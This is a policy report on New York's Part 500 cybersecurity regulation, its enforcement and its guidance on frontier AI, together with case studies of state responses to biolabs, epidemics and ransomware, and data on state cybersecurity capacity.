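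The regulation places extra duties on the largest companies, which it calls Class A. These companies have at least $20 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' business in New York, and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. The employee and $1 billion figures include affiliates anywhere in the world that share the company's computer systems or security programme. Class A companies need independent audits of their programmes, closer control of powerful user accounts, and software that monitors individual machines for suspicious activity.

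A company qualifies for a limited exemption if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in revenue or less than $15 million in assets. An exempt company doesn't need a CISO or an annual penetration test. It must still assess its risks, supervise its suppliers and report incidents (Data Protection Report, *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment*, 2026).

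### Changes from 2017 to 2025

The original rule, reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500* (2017), took effect on 1 March 2017 and left companies more discretion. They had to use multi-factor authentication for logins from outside their networks, but elsewhere they could choose other controls based on their risk assessments. A company that monitored its systems continuously could skip the annual penetration test.

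DFS began work on tougher rules in July 2022. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023) gives the department's reasons: attackers had become more sophisticated, attacks had become easier to carry out, and companies could now buy better defences at a reasonable cost. DFS published a proposal that November and a revised one in June 2023, and trade groups commented on both. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023) supported the department's aim of better governance, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) commented on the revised version.

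The amendments took effect on 1 November 2023 and added the Class A duties, the notice of extortion payments and the option of admitting non-compliance. DFS phased them in, giving companies one month to prepare for the new notices, a year for the new rules on boards, encryption and response plans, and 18 months for automated scanning and the extra Class A software. The last requirements began on 1 November 2025. Orrick's *NYDFS’ amendments go into effect on November 1* (2025) reports that they made MFA compulsory for everyone with access to a company's systems and required companies to keep an inventory of their equipment. Ropes & Gray's *NYDFS Regulated Entities Face Stronger Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) describes detailed answers on MFA that DFS published soon afterwards.

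A state agency can therefore revise a technical rule as threats change. But more than three years passed between the first draft and the last deadline, which is a long time in AI development.

### Enforcement

DFS investigates possible violations and usually settles them through a consent order, in which the company agrees to pay a penalty and fix the problem. The table lists six results from August 2025 to November 2026.

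| Company | Main failures, according to DFS | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator | No MFA for web access to email; no policy for deleting old data; late notice of a breach | $2 million | 14 August 2025 |
| A group of car insurers | Online quote tools that exposed driving licence numbers | Over $19 million in total | October 2025 |
| Two Delta Dental insurers | Inadequate policies for responding to incidents and deleting data | $2.25 million | April 2026 |
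| Order Express, a money transmitter | Inadequate risk assessment | $250,000 | August 2026 |
| Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company | No full risk assessment for almost four years; gaps in MFA | $4.75 million | 19 November 2026 |
| Rocket Mortgage | Unreported or late-reported incidents; gaps in MFA; no policy for deleting old data | $2 million | 19 November 2026 |

The licence gives DFS power over companies far from New York. Rocket is based in Detroit, Mr. Cooper was based near Dallas, and Order Express is in Chicago, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*. DFS can also hold a company responsible when an attack comes through someone else's product. The Delta Dental case began when hackers exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and took 60,000 files, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Fines Delta Dental for Lapses Leading to Data Breach* (2026).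 In the car insurers' case, Orrick (2025) describes quote tools that automatically filled in a person's sensitive details after a visitor typed very little.

The signed certifications have been a weak safeguard. Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* reports that Healthplex certified full compliance for every year from 2018 to 2022 despite falling short, and that it found its breach in November 2021 but told DFS in April 2022. The hacked mailbox held more than 100,000 emails with personal and health information, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways From the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*.

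On-site inspection worked better at Rocket Mortgage. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that DFS learned of six email break-ins, dating from December 2019 to August 2021, only when its examiners visited the company in October 2021. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) counts seven late reports. A state that relied on companies' own statements could have missed the break-ins altogether.

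Even so, five years passed between that visit and the penalty. The penalties are also small for large companies. Rocket had bought Mr. Cooper for $14.2 billion. Mr. Cooper's penalty came to about 32 cents for each of the 14.7 million current and former customers whose data its breach exposed, although most of them lived outside New York.

James Lee, who leads the Identity Theft Resource Center, told LaMantia that the settlement shows New York can enforce its rules. The six cases support that claim, but all of them concerned stolen or poorly protected data, so they don't show that Part 500 could stop an attack that shuts down payments across the country.

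### DFS's guidance on AI

In October 2024 DFS sent the companies it regulates a letter about AI and cybersecurity. It warned that attackers could use AI to imitate a colleague's voice or face, and to find weaknesses and write malicious software more quickly. It also warned that companies using AI might collect large amounts of data worth stealing, and might depend on suppliers with poor security. DFS used the letter to explain how to meet existing duties and imposed no new ones. For example, it advised companies to prefer forms of MFA that a faked voice or video cannot defeat, such as a physical security key.

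On 21 May 2026, DFS issued two letters that addressed frontier models. One warned chief information security officers that models able to find and exploit weaknesses at unprecedented speed would soon be more widely available, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* describes this letter as narrower than the 2024 one. The other letter listed defences to consider when threats rise, and named the release of frontier models as one possible cause. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance “in a heightened cybersecurity environment”* (2026) suggests that DFS was reacting partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model reportedly able to find security flaws on its own.

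Neither letter is binding. But the National Law Review article points out that DFS examiners have often later used such advice as a benchmark, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

DFS went further on 10 September, in its seventh cybersecurity letter that year. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) explains that companies must update their risk assessments after changes that may materially affect their risk, and that DFS gave frontier AI models as an example. The release of a new model in California can therefore require a New York insurer to update its risk assessment under a rule that DFS already enforces. According to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance*, the department had found that many companies' assessments failed to account for new technology.

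Companies can follow this advice without access to classified information, which weakens the argument that only the federal government is competent to handle cyber defence. This doesn't show that states can test models for dangerous abilities, which is a different task. DFS also has a role under New York's frontier AI law, but its authority under Part 500 covers financial companies, not the developers whose models might help attack them.

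### A breach at an insurer, hour by hour

Suppose a publicly traded health insurer in Connecticut is licensed to sell policies in New York. An attacker uses an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the insurer's claims website, then copies the unencrypted medical records of 80,000 people, including 20,000 New Yorkers. Both HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, and Part 500 apply to the insurer.

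| Time | What happens | What the insurer must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | The attacker gets in and starts copying records | Nothing new, because nobody there knows | None |
| Tuesday, 5 a.m. (hour 20) | Ransomware locks the claims system | Start its incident response plan | Part 500, section 500.16 |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | Security staff determine that this is a reportable incident | Notify DFS by Friday, 9 a.m. (hour 96) | Part 500, section 500.17(a) |
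| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | The same finding | Report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, once CISA's rule is in force |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. (hour 48) | The insurer pays the attacker | Notify DFS by Thursday, 9 a.m. (hour 72), and explain within 30 days | Part 500, section 500.17(c) |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. (hour 48) | The same payment | Report it to CISA within 24 hours | The 2022 act, once CISA's rule is in force |
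| Wednesday, 3 p.m. (hour 54) | Executives decide that investors would consider the attack important | File a public report by the following Tuesday | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 |
| Within 30 days of discovery | Staff work out whose records the attacker took | Write to the New Yorkers affected; notify the attorney general, the Department of State and the state police | New York General Business Law, section 899-aa |
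| Within 60 days of discovery | The same work continues | Write to everyone affected; notify the federal health department and the media | HIPAA breach rule |
| 15 April of the next year | The annual filing falls due | Certify compliance or admit failures | Part 500, section 500.17(b) |

The notice of the ransom payment is due a day before the notice of the attack because the deadlines start from different events. The insurer would probably send both notices at once.

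A company can satisfy both New York law and HIPAA with one letter to each customer, since the state statute doesn't require a second letter to people already notified under HIPAA. It is safer to send that letter within New York's 30-day deadline. But Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* concludes from the Delta Dental case that complying with HIPAA does not satisfy all of an insurer's cybersecurity obligations in New York.

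Every duty in the table would be the same if the attacker had not used AI. The insurer must prepare an analysis of how and why the attack succeeded, and DFS can request it, so DFS might learn that a model was involved. It could then ask whether the insurer had updated its risk assessment when such models appeared, but it could not use Part 500 to make the developer fix the model.

The regulation can reach a developer indirectly, as a supplier. If the insurer also used the developer's model to process claims, giving the developer access to customers' information, the insurer would have to set minimum security standards for the developer and check periodically that it met them.

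### Duplicate reporting

Companies complain that they must report the same attack to too many agencies. The insurer in the example reports to four state bodies in New York and up to three federal ones. It must also notify Connecticut's insurance department, which allows three business days, and perhaps officials in other states where its customers live. The people who know enough to write these reports are often the ones trying to stop the attack. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, has said its members' chief information security officers spend 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance.

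The complaint is fair, but removing state rules would not solve the problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 federal agencies. Agencies also need the reports for different purposes. DFS uses them to check whether an insurer can still pay claims and protect its customers, CISA to warn other possible victims, and the SEC to make sure investors learn of serious losses.

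Some of New York's duplication is deliberate, because a company must report an attack to DFS whenever it has to report it to another government body. The extra report takes less work because the company must already prepare a similar one. Agencies could probably fix the duplication easily by accepting each other's forms.

Congress has adopted part of that remedy. Under the 2022 act, a company doesn't have to report to CISA if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule and the two agencies have agreed to share it. A report to DFS doesn't qualify. Congress could extend the exception to state regulators without taking away any of their authority.

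### How Part 500 spread to other rules

Insurance regulators from all the states draft model laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In October 2017, less than eight months after Part 500 took effect, they adopted a model law on data security with many of the same elements, including a risk-based programme, supervision of suppliers and notice to the state regulator within 72 hours. According to a drafting note, an insurer that complies with Part 500 should also be in compliance with the model law.

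A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. South Carolina was the first state to enact this one, in 2018, and more than twenty others have followed, some with changes such as Connecticut's deadline of three business days. In 2017, the U.S. Treasury encouraged the effort but recommended that Congress set national requirements if the states had not produced uniform ones within five years, with supervision and enforcement left to state regulators. By 2022, many states had not enacted the model law, and Congress had not set national requirements.

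Part 500 also influenced federal law. Through its Safeguards Rule, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act to financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage lenders and car dealers that arrange loans. The original rule was short and general. In 2019 the FTC proposed more specific duties, which it said it had based mainly on Part 500 and the insurance model law. The final version, adopted in 2021, requires a written risk assessment, encryption, MFA, regular testing and a qualified person to run the security programme.

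Two of the five commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented. They had objected in 2019 that New York's rule was too new for anyone to know how well it worked. That was a reasonable criticism, and others copying Part 500 doesn't prove that it reduces breaches. But the FTC's decision is evidence against the claim that only the federal government has the knowledge to write technical security rules.

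In training slides published as Privacy Security Academy's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), DFS describes Part 500 as the model for the Safeguards Rule, the insurance law and a similar model law from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. DFS has an interest in claiming this influence, but the FTC's explanation supports the claim about the Safeguards Rule.

### Hospitals, water systems and residents' data

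New York regulates hospitals through their state operating licences. Its hospital cybersecurity rule (10 NYCRR 405.46) took effect in October 2024, and hospitals had a year to comply with most of it. Much of the rule follows the 2017 version of Part 500. A hospital must appoint a CISO, assess its risks and test its defences every year, and use MFA for logins from outside its network unless the CISO approves an alternative. It must also tell the state health department within 72 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. The department originally proposed a two-hour deadline.

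The hospital rule applies to hospitals located in New York, so its reach is shorter than Part 500's. A Tennessee hospital chain must follow it for any hospital it runs in Buffalo, including the computer systems that hospital depends on, but not for its hospitals in Nashville. The rule affects software companies elsewhere only through their contracts with New York hospitals.

Water systems are even more local, and many belong to towns or cities. New York's Public Health Law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to prepare emergency plans that consider cyberattacks. In July 2025 state agencies proposed more detailed rules for drinking water and sewage plants. The drinking-water proposal would require systems serving more than 3,300 people to have a cybersecurity programme and report incidents within 24 hours. Systems serving more than 50,000 would have further duties. These rules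 have no enforcement record like Part 500's. They also bind the water system but not the manufacturer of its control equipment, which may be in another state or abroad.

Federal law already requires water systems of that size to assess the risks to their electronic systems. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it. The states argued that the agency had exceeded its powers, which doesn't mean they thought the danger was exclusively federal. But their lawsuit shows that some states will resist this work when the federal government asks for it, partly because small water systems have little money for it.

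The SHIELD Act has the longest reach because it applies to any business that holds New Yorkers' private information. It requires reasonable steps to protect that information, which includes a name together with a card number and its security code. The act's wording covers an Oregon shop that holds such details for one New Yorker, although a New York court could hear a case only if the shop had a sufficient connection to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation of the security duty. To limit duplication, the act treats companies that comply with Part 500 or HIPAA's security rules as meeting that duty.

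States can also enforce their data laws together. In October 2026, New York and Connecticut obtained $2.7 million from a children's health network and its IT manager over a 2024 breach, according to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*. The two attorneys general alleged that the companies had failed to take common security measures.

California relies more on general duties to regulate lenders. In August 2026 its financial regulator settled with Academy Mortgage, a Utah company, over a 2023 ransomware attack that exposed 284,443 people, 34,452 of them Californians. Mondaq's *California Consent Order Highlights Cybersecurity Documentation And Vendor Oversight Risks* reports that the regulator relied on the state's mortgage-licensing law, its reasonable-security requirement and the FTC's Safeguards Rule. The order cited inadequate risk assessments and no full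 security audit between 2017 and 2023. Lee (2026), in *California penalizes Academy Mortgage over 2023 data breach*, adds that the regulator criticised the directors for poor oversight.

Academy agreed to pay $825,000, or about $24 for each Californian affected, without admitting or denying the findings. By then it had sold its lending business and was closing down. California's approach avoids another detailed rulebook. In this case, it let the state enforce federal standards that were partly based on New York's. But a lender may learn what counts as reasonable security only after a breach. New York's more detailed rule gives companies clearer notice of what is required, but they have to keep up with its amendments.

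Ohio offers companies an incentive instead. Under a 2018 law, a business whose security programme follows a recognised standard can use that as a defence if people sue it for negligence after a breach. The law does not require businesses to adopt such a programme, report attacks to the state or submit to inspections.

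## Emergencies as evidence of who acts

A state can have good rules and still lack the people, money or nerve to use them when something goes wrong. Five emergencies since 2020 are better evidence than the rules themselves of whether states can and will act. In each, state or local officials made most of the decisions but also depended on federal help, which sometimes came late or not at all.

### The Reedley laboratory

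Reedley is a farming town of about 26,000 people near Fresno, California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforces the city's building code, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that had stood empty for years. Workers let her in, and she found freezers, thousands of vials, some with labels such as "HIV", and about 1,000 laboratory mice. The fullest public account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party). The report relies heavily on what local officials told the committee's investigators.

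Harper reported the site to Fresno County and the FBI. According to the local officials, the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction. The city then obtained an inspection warrant and searched the warehouse on 16 March 2023. County health staff inspected it in April, and state health staff in early May. None of them needed a special law on pathogens. The company had no laboratory permit and had never registered as a producer of medical waste, and a court allowed officials to clear the site as a public nuisance.

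They had much more trouble finding out what was in the vials. Local officials said CDC staff refused to speak to them and hung up on them several times. The CDC sent a team in May, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The team read the labels, listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including tuberculosis and malaria, and reported no evidence of select agents. It tested nothing, although many vials had no label or a code that nobody could read, and local officials offered to pay for the tests. A CDC official wrote that there was no urgent need, because most of what the team could identify was outside the agency's authority or not a serious threat to the public.

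In July, local officials and contractors clearing the building reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola". One official emailed the CDC on the afternoon of 6 July. By the time the CDC answered the next morning, the samples had already been sent for destruction under the court's timetable, so nobody can now say what they were.

The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek's *CDC Responds to Claims About Chinese Biolab in California*. Part of the disagreement is about law. Local officials said a CDC official told them the agency could not legally test samples unless the label named a select agent, but the committee found no law that forbade it. California is also open to criticism. Its health department inspected the warehouse, but no state laboratory appears to have tested the vials.

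Disposal cost $350,000. The Office of Congressman Jim Costa's *Biolab was found in Vegas* reports that no federal grant paid for it, and that the city used a decades-old ordinance to try to recover the money from the property. The city and county also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials, which was dismissed only recently. Federal agents arrested the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in October 2023, but the charges concerned mislabelled medical tests and false statements to the FDA, not the pathogens.

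In January 2026, Las Vegas police searched a second site, a house owned by a company connected to Zhu's name, after a tip that it contained a laboratory, according to Little Apple Post's *Police discover massive bio lab at a home in Nevada* (2026). Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* reports more than 1,200 samples in the garage, most of them too degraded to identify. It says that Zhu's arrest led investigators to the house, but that arrest came more than two years earlier, so the tip was probably the immediate cause of the search. The FBI assisted the local police. According to TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found*, Zhu's lawyer told reporters that his client had nothing to do with any laboratory in the house.

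Howell (2026) argues in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* that policymakers need to improve oversight of biological research. Little has changed so far. In August 2023, Fresno's city council gave first approval to an ordinance on laboratories. California's new DNA law would not have stopped Zhu, because it covers DNA made to order, whereas the CDC noted that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens in Reedley.

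Reedley is therefore good evidence that state and local officials have the legal power to close a dangerous laboratory, but it does little to show that they can find one, because Harper came across this one while investigating a hose.

### COVID-19 in Washington State

The first confirmed COVID-19 case in the United States was a man who had come home from Wuhan to Snohomish County, Washington. A local clinic and health officials spotted the case in January 2020, and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta confirmed it.

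Testing then went badly, partly because both federal and state rules slowed detection. The CDC sent test kits to state laboratories in early February, but a faulty component left most of them unable to use the kits, and until 29 February FDA rules barred other laboratories from using their own tests without its approval. Researchers running a flu study in Seattle tested without approval and, at the end of February, found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, which meant that it was already spreading locally. State regulators later told the researchers to stop as well, because their laboratory was not certified to test patients.

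Governor Jay Inslee declared an emergency on 29 February. He closed schools in three counties on 12 March and across the state the next day, then closed restaurants and bars. On 23 March he ordered people to stay at home except for essential activities. All of this rested on state law, while President Donald Trump's guidelines on distancing were only advice. On 13 April Trump said of decisions to reopen that a president's "authority is total", but three days later he told the governors that they would decide for themselves. He never tried to use the power he had claimed, and no court had to decide whether he had it. Inslee's emergency lasted 32 months, which helps to explain why many legislatures have since put time limits on their governors' emergency powers.

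The federal government did things that Washington State could not have done. It barred most foreign travellers from China and later restricted traffic over the Canadian border. It sent a CDC team to a nursing home in Kirkland where many residents were dying. It also lent the state ventilators and sent the Army to build a field hospital in Seattle. The state gave back most of the ventilators, and the hospital closed without treating a patient. In March 2020 Congress set aside $150 billion for state, local and tribal governments, which had lost tax revenue just as their costs rose.

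Vaccines show the division most clearly. The federal government paid companies to develop and manufacture them, the FDA decided whether they were safe and effective enough to use, and federal officials bought the doses and divided them among the states. Washington State then decided who would get them first and where. It also joined California, Oregon and Nevada in reviewing the FDA's evidence independently. In August 2021 Inslee ordered state employees, health workers and school staff to get vaccinated by 18 October. States had the power to do this, while the Supreme Court blocked the federal rule for large employers. But no state could realistically have paid for several vaccines at once before knowing whether any would work. If an engineered pathogen ever calls for a new vaccine within months, the competence version of the exclusivity claim is correct on this point.

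### Measles in Texas

The 2025 measles outbreak was a smaller and more ordinary test. In late January, Texas health officials reported the first two cases in Gaines County, a rural area on the New Mexico border where many children were unvaccinated. By the time the state declared the outbreak over on 18 August, it had confirmed 762 cases, 99 people had been hospitalized, and two school-aged children had died. New Mexico dealt with its own outbreak, in which an adult died.

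County and state staff traced contacts, ran vaccination clinics and advised schools to keep exposed, unvaccinated children at home. CDC scientists came in March at the state's invitation. That month, the federal health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and localities, and Dallas County called off more than 50 vaccination clinics. Texas had all the legal power it needed, but some of its local health departments relied on money that the federal government could cancel at short notice.

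Texas had also weakened its own prevention by letting parents refuse school vaccinations for reasons of conscience. The state's legislature acted lawfully, and people in New Mexico had no say in the decision. Frazier's complaint that citizens should not have to live with the decisions of legislators they cannot vote out applies to weak state rules as well as strict ones.

### Saint Paul and Nevada

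On Friday 25 July 2025, staff in Saint Paul, Minnesota's capital, found intruders using privileged accounts on a backup server. The city's presentation to state legislators, *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), describes what followed. The city hired a private response firm on Saturday. On Monday the attackers tried to encrypt the city's servers, and the city shut down its whole network. On Tuesday the mayor declared a local emergency and the governor sent in the National Guard. The city council later extended the emergency (City of Saint Paul, *Saint Paul City Council Extends Local State of Emergency*).

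In *Emergency Executive Order 25-08*, Governor Tim Walz (2025) wrote that he was activating the Guard because the attack had "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities". He put the Guard on state active duty, meaning that its members served under his command and the state paid for them. They installed monitoring software on thousands of city devices and helped more than 3,000 employees reset their passwords in person in an auditorium. They left on 14 August, after 17 days.

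The FBI led the criminal investigation and the forensic work. CISA shared what it knew about similar attacks. Three days before the city detected the break-in, it had published a warning about Interlock, the ransomware group that claimed responsibility. Emergency calls and payroll kept working. The city refused to pay a ransom, so the attackers published stolen files on 11 August.

The city told legislators that the files came from a Parks and Recreation drive, not from core city services. That may have been true, but *St. Paul data breach* (Wald, 2026) reports that almost a year later the city was notifying 12,484 people about the breach. Recovery was also slower than the presentation suggests. The city had restored 75 percent of its systems by 22 October, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025).

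Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026) reports that St. Paul's immediate response to the cyberattack cost $2.5 million, excluding spending on better defences, and that the city's after-action report was still pending in March. Walz authorised $1.2 million in state disaster assistance, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*.

In April 2026 the Minnesota National Guard deployed cyber specialists again, sending 15 to Winona County after the county's second cyberattack of the year, as CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack* reports.

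In mid-May 2025 a Nevada state employee downloaded what looked like a legitimate tool from a malicious website. Attackers then stayed in the state's system unnoticed for more than 100 days. On 24 August they deleted backups and encrypted the state's main group of virtual machines. The Nevada Commission on Homeland Security's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an account of the response by Tim Galluzi, the state's chief information officer. His staff cut off the network quickly, and the state's cyber insurance provided money and a list of pre-approved contractors. Some people worked 18 to 20 hours a day for the first two weeks.

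Nevada paid no ransom. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025) reports that the state restored statewide services in 28 days and recovered about 90 percent of the affected data. Outside contractors cost about $1.3 million, according to the state's after-action report. These results are respectable, but the state reported them itself, and it had gone three months without noticing the attack.

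CISA searched Nevada's networks at the state's request and at no charge, and advised it on emergency grants. The FBI helped to investigate. But The Record noted that CISA was facing criticism at the time for withdrawing support from states. It had cut its backing for a centre that warns state and local governments about attacks, and Arizona officials had complained that it gave them no help after an attack on a state website for election candidates. A governor can ask for a federal team but cannot require the federal government to send one.

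Nevada's legislature responded by unanimously passing Assembly Bill 1. If the governor declares a cybersecurity emergency, Galluzi can now take command of technical staff from across the executive branch. He has been assembling a reaction force from the best of them. The state is organising for the next attack on its own computers, but the law gives it no new power over the people who write malicious software or the companies whose products attackers exploit.

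### The dispute over water systems

States do not always want this work. Most states enforce federal drinking-water law with the approval of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their inspectors visit each water system every few years for a "sanitary survey" of its wells, pumps, treatment and management. On 3 March 2023, the EPA said in a memorandum that these surveys must also cover the security of any computers that control the water. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the state would have to make the utility fix it.

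Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court that April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new legal duty without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, as federal law requires for such rules. They also argued that Congress had already dealt with the subject. Since 2018, federal law has required water systems to assess their cybersecurity risks, but it exempts systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer and gives state inspectors no role. The memorandum would also have covered these small systems, many of which have no computer specialist.

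The court suspended the memorandum in July without a final ruling, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, apparently using a default password. The utility switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. An inspector with a checklist might have caught the password, but quite possibly none would have visited in time, since the surveys are years apart.

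The three states had a decent legal case, but their suit left most of the country without routine federal or state inspections of cybersecurity at small water systems. The states that sued did not quickly adopt rules of their own.

In July 2026, a wave of cyberattacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and state officials led the recovery effort (Hunter, 2026, *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*).

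### The 2025 preparedness order

In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, whose position is very different from the White House's later statements on AI. The order says that states, localities and even individuals can best own and manage preparedness, with the federal government supporting them. It gives "cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes, and space weather" as examples of the risks that local decisions should address, but does not mention epidemics among them.

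The order directed federal officials to write a national resilience strategy and review their policies on critical infrastructure. It gave the states no money and no new legal power, which an executive order cannot grant.

The order weakens the claim that only the federal government is competent to deal with serious cyber risk, because this administration listed cyberattacks first among the things states should prepare for. But it doesn't contradict the administration's position on AI. A president can want Minnesota to defend its own water plants and also want Congress alone to set rules for the companies whose models might help someone attack those plants.

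### Response and prevention at the source

The table compares the five emergencies.

| Emergency | Who detected it | Legal power behind the response | Money and expertise | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reedley laboratory, 2022–23 | A city code officer, by chance | City and county, with state-court warrants | Local budget and contractors; a brief CDC visit | Nobody tested the vials |
| COVID-19 in Washington, from 2020 | A local clinic, then a CDC laboratory; Seattle researchers found local spread | Governor for closures and vaccination orders; federal government for borders and drug approval | Federal money, vaccines and supplies; state and local health staff | Federal test kits, and rules that kept other laboratories from testing |
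| Measles in Texas, 2025 | Local and state health officials | State and counties | State and local staff; CDC scientists and federal grants | Low vaccination; sudden loss of grants |
| Saint Paul, 2025 | City security staff | Mayor and governor; FBI for the criminal case | Private firm, state-funded Guard, FBI, CISA | Attackers stole data; slow recovery |
| Nevada, 2025 | State technical staff, after more than 100 days | State; FBI for the criminal case | Insurance, contractors, CISA, FBI | Late detection; attackers deleted backups |

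These cases are strong evidence that states keep authority over a danger even when it is large, comes from abroad or might be the work of an enemy. They are much weaker evidence for a state law on frontier developers. Officials in each case had power because the thing they needed to control was in their territory. Harper could enter the warehouse in Reedley, Inslee could close a bar in Spokane, and Minnesota could rebuild a city's network. They could not control the laboratories elsewhere that had sold the pathogens, the flights from Wuhan or Interlock.

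A frontier AI law tries to regulate a company before it has hurt anyone, and the company is often in another state. Sending the National Guard to Saint Paul does not establish that Minnesota may tell a developer in San Francisco how to test a model. That authority needs another source, such as the rule in *Ross* that a state may set conditions on what companies sell there. California is in a stronger position than Minnesota because a developer with offices in San Francisco is in California's territory, much as the warehouse was.

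Paying for the damage does give a state a good reason to want a say in preventing it. That reason is stronger when nobody else is working on prevention, and the federal government did little of it in several of these cases. The House committee noted that federal law requires photo identification to buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, because people can turn it into methamphetamine. It found no such requirement for buying a pathogen, unless the pathogen is a select agent.

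## Measurements of state capacity and results

Five emergencies can't show how the other states would have coped, or how much harm state rules prevented. Surveys and statistical studies cover more states, so they are a better test of the competence version of the exclusivity claim. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, puts that claim strongly, although he opposes broad preemption of state AI laws. He writes that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity, expertise, and resources" than the states. He thinks that Illinois on its best day has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has on its worst. This is hard to dispute for whole governments, but less clear for the particular offices that would do the work.

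### What state security chiefs report

In late October 2025, an association of state technology officials (NASCIO) and the consulting firm Deloitte began surveying state chief information security officers. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026) has responses from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The table compares some of the answers with those from 2022.

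| Answer | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely confident that the state's data and systems are protected | 48% | 22% |
| Staff have the skills for present and foreseeable needs | 38% | 22% |
| The state outsources some or all of its incident response | 27% | 65% |
| The state turns to the Department of Homeland Security in an incident | 48% | 25% |
| The state turns to MS-ISAC, a shared warning centre, in an incident | 58% | 24% |
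| The state turns to the National Guard in an incident | 38% | 27% |

(Deloitte's press release gives 26 percent for the first figure in 2026, but the study itself has 22.)

Sixteen percent of the chiefs also reported a budget cut, up from none in 2024. They worry even more about local governments, and none was very confident in how cities and counties protect themselves.

The figure for staff skills rose to 47 percent in 2024 before falling by more than half. Attackers with AI tools probably raised the standard that the chiefs had in mind, since state employees can't have lost that much skill in two years. The fall in confidence may partly have the same cause.

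The survey records officials' opinions, and nobody tested the networks. Officials who want bigger budgets have a reason to sound worried, and Deloitte sells cybersecurity services to states. The questions also concern the computers of state and local governments, not the companies that states regulate. DFS could supervise insurers well even if New York protected its own payroll system badly. The survey did not include federal agencies, so it can't show that they would do better.

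The survey responses are better evidence of how much states depend on others. Contractors now handle much of the work after an attack. In 88 percent of the responses, the state follows a catalogue of security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

### A warning centre without federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) collects attack data from its members' networks and warns the other members. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. For more than 20 years, federal subsidies made membership free for state and local governments.

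On 6 March 2025 the federal government stopped funding ten categories of MS-ISAC's work, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025). Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) puts the cut at $10 million. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, paid for the services itself until 30 September, when the remaining federal support ended, and then charged members fees.

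Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory, on the day its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70 percent, and only 21 states remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies there lost the service. Connecticut found the money but doesn't know whether it can continue.

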